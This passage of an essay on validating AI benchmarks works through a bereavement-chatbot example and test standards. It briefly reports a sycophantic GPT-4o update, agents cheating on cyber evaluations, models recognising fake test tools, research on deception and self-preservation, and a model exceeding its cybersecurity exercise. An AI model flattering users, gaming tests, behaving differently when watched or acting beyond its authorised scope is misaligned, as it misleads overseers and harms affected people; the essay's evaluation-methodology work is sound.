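In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. A thumbs-up is reasonable evidence of a helpful reply if users mostly reward help, but people also like flattery, so training for thumbs-ups can increase both help and flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual evaluations and in a trial with a small share of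 users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Moore and colleagues quote the company's acknowledgement that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including about "emotional over-reliance".

Agents can also raise a score without having the ability it is meant to measure. UK AISI reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. If a benchmark only checks whether the answer is right, an agent that finds a shortcut gets the same mark as one that solves the problem.

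A release criterion can mislead even if nobody trains on the measure. Suppose the company will release any version that scores at least 82. It tests 20 versions that each have a true average of 80, using a fresh set of 200 messages for each. With a standard error of 1.7, each version has about a 12% chance of reaching 82 by luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 reaches it is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. The company can correct for this by retesting the highest-scoring version on new messages and counting only the second score.

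Testing on new messages isn't enough if the company has trained the chatbot to score well with the judge. If the judge gives higher scores for words about feelings, the chatbot will use more of them in reply to any message, and its score will rise on the new messages too. The company therefore needs evidence from people or methods that played no part in the training, such as ratings by bereaved readers who don't know which version they are reading. It should also check qualities the benchmark doesn't measure, such as whether the practical advice is correct, because training may have made them worse.

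A company that trains its chatbot to score well on a benchmark has to test again whether the score predicts how the chatbot behaves in use. Suppose that attunement scores correlated at 0.6 with how well users felt understood, across 30 chatbots that hadn't been trained on the benchmark. That correlation describes what usually accompanies a high score when developers aren't aiming for one. After training, the company would have to randomly assign users to the old or new version and see whether those using the new one feel better understood. If it had trained the chatbot to pass a safety test, it would also have to check whether the chatbot had become safer or only better at recognising the test.

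## What should evaluators show before they rely on a score?

An evaluator who reports that a chatbot named the user's feeling in most of its replies needs much less evidence than a company that wants to open a bereavement service based on that score. Published test standards help both, but some are much more useful than others when people disagree about what a test should measure.

### Existing standards

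The most thorough standards come from educational testing. The 2014 *Standards* that the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes with two partner organisations contain 26 requirements on validity alone, and many apply directly to AI benchmarks. Test developers who combine several measures into a composite score have to explain why. Those who rely on expert ratings have to report what training the experts had and whether they worked independently. If people are likely to interpret a score in a way that nobody has checked, the developer has to warn them.

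The *Standards* also divide responsibility between the people who make a test and the people who use it. In one example, a school district tests whether children are ready for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The test's makers have to show that it measures readiness, but the district has to justify turning children away, since those with low scores might benefit most from kindergarten. Similarly, a company that bases a release decision on somebody else's benchmark has to justify that use itself.

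These rules work even when a theory is disputed, because they require developers to defend one stated interpretation, not to get everyone to accept it. But they are about people taking tests, so they don't cover models that have seen the questions in training or that behave better when they recognise a test. A new edition may fill some of these gaps. The three organisations have named the committee that is revising the *Standards* (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that members of one of the three, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), wanted the new edition to address AI. The 2014 edition is still current, and NCME (2026) scheduled a session on the revision for its April meeting.

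In their checklist for language models, Bean and colleagues ask the makers of a benchmark to define what it measures, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models having already seen the questions, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they want its makers to explain any they skip.

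One suggestion for a construct without an agreed definition is to state at least what it is not. For example, repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. The test with shuffled replies also relies only on agreement about what attunement is not. But an evaluator could work through nearly the whole checklist using one definition of attunement without discovering that another definition reverses the ranking.

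*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim rather than the benchmark. It first distinguishes claims about something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on questions from an algebra textbook, from claims about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. If a model's results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predict its accuracy on the textbook questions, people can use that prediction without agreeing on what mathematical reasoning is. The claim that the model reasons as well as a human expert needs far more evidence, including evidence about how reasoning relates to other abilities.

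This framework is the most helpful of the three when a theory is disputed, because it lets evaluators keep the claims that don't depend on the theory. But it needs an outcome that people accept, which doesn't always exist. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to judge 19 studies of properties that could make an AI system hard to control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They had to leave out the check against an accepted standard because none of these properties has one.

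Their results also show how much the framework's ratings depend on the raters. Three of the researchers independently rated each study's evidence as reasonable, insufficient or something to treat with caution, and took the majority view. They concluded that the evidence leaned weakly against current models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. Stricter scoring would have changed the verdict to "highly implausible", while more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible". Anyone who publishes such ratings should therefore also publish the reasons for them.

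Government bodies have so far concentrated on how to run tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the American standards agency's request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes how to design evaluations and interpret results from its best-practice document. NIST has since drafted a method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

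### Seven proposed requirements

The requirements in the table are a new proposal, not an established standard. They are based partly on published requirements, but each addresses a particular failure in research on grief or AI. Nobody has tested whether evaluators who follow them make better decisions.

| Requirement | Failure it responds to |
|---|---|
| Name the definition and its main rivals | Three defensible definitions of attunement rank the same three replies in three different orders |
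| State the population | The Yale grief study covered mostly older widows, but its results dismayed parents of murdered children |
| Say in advance what result would count against the measure | Clinicians explained away calm patients by saying they were in denial |
| Test against rival constructs and with other methods | BBQ's gender-bias score agreed better with its own race-bias score than with other benchmarks' gender scores |
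| Report individual cases as well as averages | Average depression rose and fell after a spouse's death, but only 22 of 185 people followed that course |
| Use a narrower name when the evidence is narrower | "More incoherent" suggested that larger models behave more erratically, when only the make-up of their errors had changed |
| Set conditions for withdrawing the score | Websites still presented the five stages of grief as fact long after researchers had found little support for them |

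An evaluator can list the rival definitions that informed critics use, though not every possible one, and report whether any of them would change the decision. Yu and colleagues also ask the makers of safety benchmarks to state whose values they used to decide what counts as harm, such as those of experts, policymakers or affected communities.

Evaluators should name the population in the same sentence as the result. The Yale researchers described their sample accurately, but few people who heard about the "normal stages of grief" also heard who had taken part. The right population also depends on the decision. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate replies equally often (12.5% of the time) in scenarios about suicide attempts. But the researchers estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about 14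 times as high, mainly because they assumed that teenagers have about 20 times as many of these conversations with ChatGPT as with Claude. A parent choosing between the two chatbots needs the rates of inadequate replies, while a regulator deciding which company to inspect first needs the estimates of potential harm.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting evaluations, partly covers the third requirement by recommending that evaluators register the protocol before the test. Registration is useful here only if the protocol names a result that could plausibly occur, as in "We will reject the benchmark if shuffled replies score as well as the originals." A protocol that says "we will reconsider if serious problems emerge" lets the evaluator decide later what is serious.

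Averages can hide scoring errors as well as differences between people. If a judge rates half of the replies 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low, its average is right even though every rating is wrong. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) makes this point about the scores that language models give to scientific manuscripts. It adds that a model can rank manuscripts much as people do while scoring every one of them too high or every one too low. Evaluators should therefore compare the judge's rating of each reply with people's ratings, and publish the worst replies in full. They can also use statistical models like those of Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), which estimate the difficulty of each question, to find the kinds of message that a chatbot handles badly.

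A validated score can stop being valid if the developer trains on the benchmark, a new model recognises the test, or the company that runs the judge updates it. Each of these should trigger a new check, and the evaluator should name the person who will withdraw the score if the check fails. A score can also stop being valid simply because time has passed. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned against situational awareness in models released up to mid-2025. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra usually recognised that the tools in UK AISI's simulations were fake.

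### Matching the evidence to the use

These requirements vary with how a score is used. The AERA *Standards* allow for stronger evidence when the stakes are higher, and Salaudeen and colleagues would require much more evidence for a claim about medical triage than for one about puzzle games. The proposal has three levels.

| Use of the score | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Describing outputs | "The judge passed 328 of 400 replies" | The messages, the scoring rule, a check on the judge and a margin of error |
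| Claiming that a model has the property | "The chatbot is attuned" | All of the above, plus a definition, results under rival definitions, tests of other explanations, and evidence from outside the benchmark |
| Training or releasing a model | "We will open the service" | Evidence about users and rare dangerous replies, a threshold chosen in advance, and a new validation after any training on the score |

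Many benchmarks are good enough for measuring performance on the kind of task they contain, but not for showing a broader ability. Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They want more clarity when people treat the same score as evidence of logical reasoning.

A company doesn't always have to establish that its system has the property being measured before it acts. Suppose a trial shows that mourners who use a chatbot do better than those who don't, and separate tests show that it responds safely to suicidal users. The company can then make a good case for opening the service without claiming that the chatbot is attuned, though someone still has to decide what "do better" means.

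Using a score in training requires different evidence from using it to decide on release, because training can raise the score without improving the replies. For release, the company has to know how bad the worst replies are and how often they occur. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that, before reviewing the evidence, the people involved agree on how much risk they will accept, and that they publish the decision and the reasons for it. Otherwise a company that has planned a launch date can easily persuade itself that whatever score it gets is high enough.

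### A worked validity argument

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's approach to machine learning in two stages. The evaluator first specifies the steps from a score to a conclusion, then establishes the conditions under which every step holds.

The company with the bereavement chatbot starts again with a narrower aim. It uses a charity's collection of 6,000 messages from bereaved people who agreed to share them. Each message hints at a feeling without naming it. For example, one man writes, "I still lay two places for dinner." The company defines attunement as responding to the hinted feeling, and names two rival definitions, giving people what they need and following their lead. The chatbot replies once to each of 400 randomly chosen messages. An LLM judge decides whether each reply responds to the hinted feeling, and passes 328 of them (82%).

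The company announced beforehand that it would abandon the benchmark if more than half of the replies still passed after it shuffled them among the messages. Only 24% did, some of them because many mourners hint at similar feelings, such as loneliness. The company also added a kind but general sentence to each of the 72 replies that had failed, and the judge changed its verdict on only four. These checks make it unlikely that the judge is just rewarding warmth.

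A panel of bereaved readers then assesses 100 of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Readers: responds to the feeling | Readers: misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: passes | 75 | 7 |
| Judge: fails | 5 | 13 |

The judge passes 82 of these replies and the readers pass 80, so it estimates the overall rate well. But it passes 7 of the 20 replies that the readers think miss the feeling. The totals are close only because the judge also fails 5 replies that the readers pass, and these errors might not cancel out for another version of the chatbot. Real judges may have the same weakness. In the benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues' LLM judge agreed with an expert on 77% of 30 replies, and most of the disagreements came when the expert inferred a meaning beyond the explicit wording.

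The whole argument looks like this:

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From the judge's pass rate to the readers' pass rate | 82% and 80% on the same replies | Supported |
| From the judge's verdict on one reply to the readers' verdict on it | The judge passed 7 of the 20 replies that the readers failed | Unsupported |
| From a pass to a response to this user's feeling, rather than general warmth | The shuffled replies and the added sentences | Supported |
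| From 400 messages to all 6,000 | A random sample, with a 95% interval of 78% to 86% | Supported |
| From this charity's users to mourners in general | None | Unsupported |
| From single replies to long conversations | None | Unsupported |
| From responding to hinted feelings to being attuned | Informed people define attunement differently | Value judgement |
| From attuned replies to mourners who are better off | No trial | Unsupported |
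| From a good overall rate to safe replies for suicidal users | Only four messages hint at suicide | Unsupported |
| From 82% to "attuned enough" | Depends on how much the missed feelings matter | Value judgement |
| From "attuned enough" to opening the service | Depends on how to weigh comfort against risk | Value judgement |

According to bereaved readers, when this charity's users hint at a feeling, the chatbot's single replies respond to it about four times in five. That is the strongest claim the evidence supports, and the company can publish it under a name such as "response to hinted feelings". It can also use the benchmark to look for problems in later versions, provided that readers check a sample of the verdicts each time.

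The company can't yet advertise its chatbot as attuned or open the service. More messages from the same charity would narrow the interval of 78% to 86% but wouldn't support any of the steps that now lack support. The company would learn more from a trial with mourners and from a large, varied set of messages that hint at suicide. Even if both went well, it would still have to defend the three value judgements or make a case for the service that doesn't depend on them.

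### Objections

Some people will object that urgent risks can't wait for validation. Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence of a catastrophic risk should lead to a search for better evidence rather than inaction, and that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. Suppose that delaying a release costs a company £1 million and would prevent £100 million of harm if a warning is right. The delay is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 1% chance of being right, so even a poor test can justify it.

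The same figures count against releasing a model because it passed a poor test, since the release would be justified only if a clean result reduced the chance of harm to below 1%. The objection therefore holds when evaluators use a poor test to justify precautions, but not to reassure people that a model is safe. The exception is when the release is itself a precaution because the version in use is giving dangerous replies. The company then only needs good reason to think that the replacement is safer.

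A flawed measure is often better than none if its errors are random, but a biased measure can be worse. Tossing a coin to choose between two chatbots will pick the better one half the time, so a benchmark that picks it 60% of the time is an improvement. A biased benchmark may pick it only 40% of the time, just as a questionnaire on bias could favour the models that gave more stereotyped answers in Kocielnik and colleagues' study. Evaluators can't find out which kind of benchmark they have without comparing it with something else. Yu and colleagues also warn that good results on safety benchmarks can create a false sense of security, which a company with no benchmark might have avoided. A company without a benchmark can usually get information in other ways, such as reading a hundred conversations or asking the mourners.

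Strict standards could favour large laboratories. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations might widen inequalities between research groups, because adopting them takes resources. The problem is serious for evidence about users, since few university groups could run a trial as large as the one by MIT and OpenAI without a company's help. But naming a rival definition, shuffling the replies or choosing a narrower name takes almost no resources, and Bean and colleagues point out that a small, well-designed set of questions can be cheaper and more valid than a large one.

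Whoever makes the larger claim should also bear the cost of validating it. A small group that publishes a benchmark to describe outputs shouldn't have to run a trial, but a company that uses the benchmark to justify a release should. Large companies would still hold most of the data about users and have an interest in how people interpret it. interface's *Position Statement* gives profit incentives and internal conflicts as reasons for outside assessment, but reports that mandatory outside assessment before release was probably the most contentious measure when the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was being drafted.

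Finally, critics could use these requirements to dismiss all safety testing, because finding a fault in a test is much easier than building a better one. Uuk and colleagues found no study strong enough for more than a "weakly plausible" judgement that a property was present, and a company could present this as evidence that the risk was low. Uuk and colleagues stress that the label describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of harm. They also ask regulators not to apply the same threshold to every kind of risk, because risks with complicated causes will tend to look less well established even when they are just as dangerous.

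Different thresholds for action are reasonable, but evaluators shouldn't describe weak evidence as strong to make sure somebody acts on it. They can answer the critics better by applying the same requirements to reassuring claims. A flaw in a test for deception doesn't show that a model is honest, and a company that says its model is honest needs evidence for that claim. Some findings also hardly depend on a disputed construct. People can argue about whether Mythos 5 was "misaligned" when it went beyond its cybersecurity exercise, but it affected real people or organisations either way.
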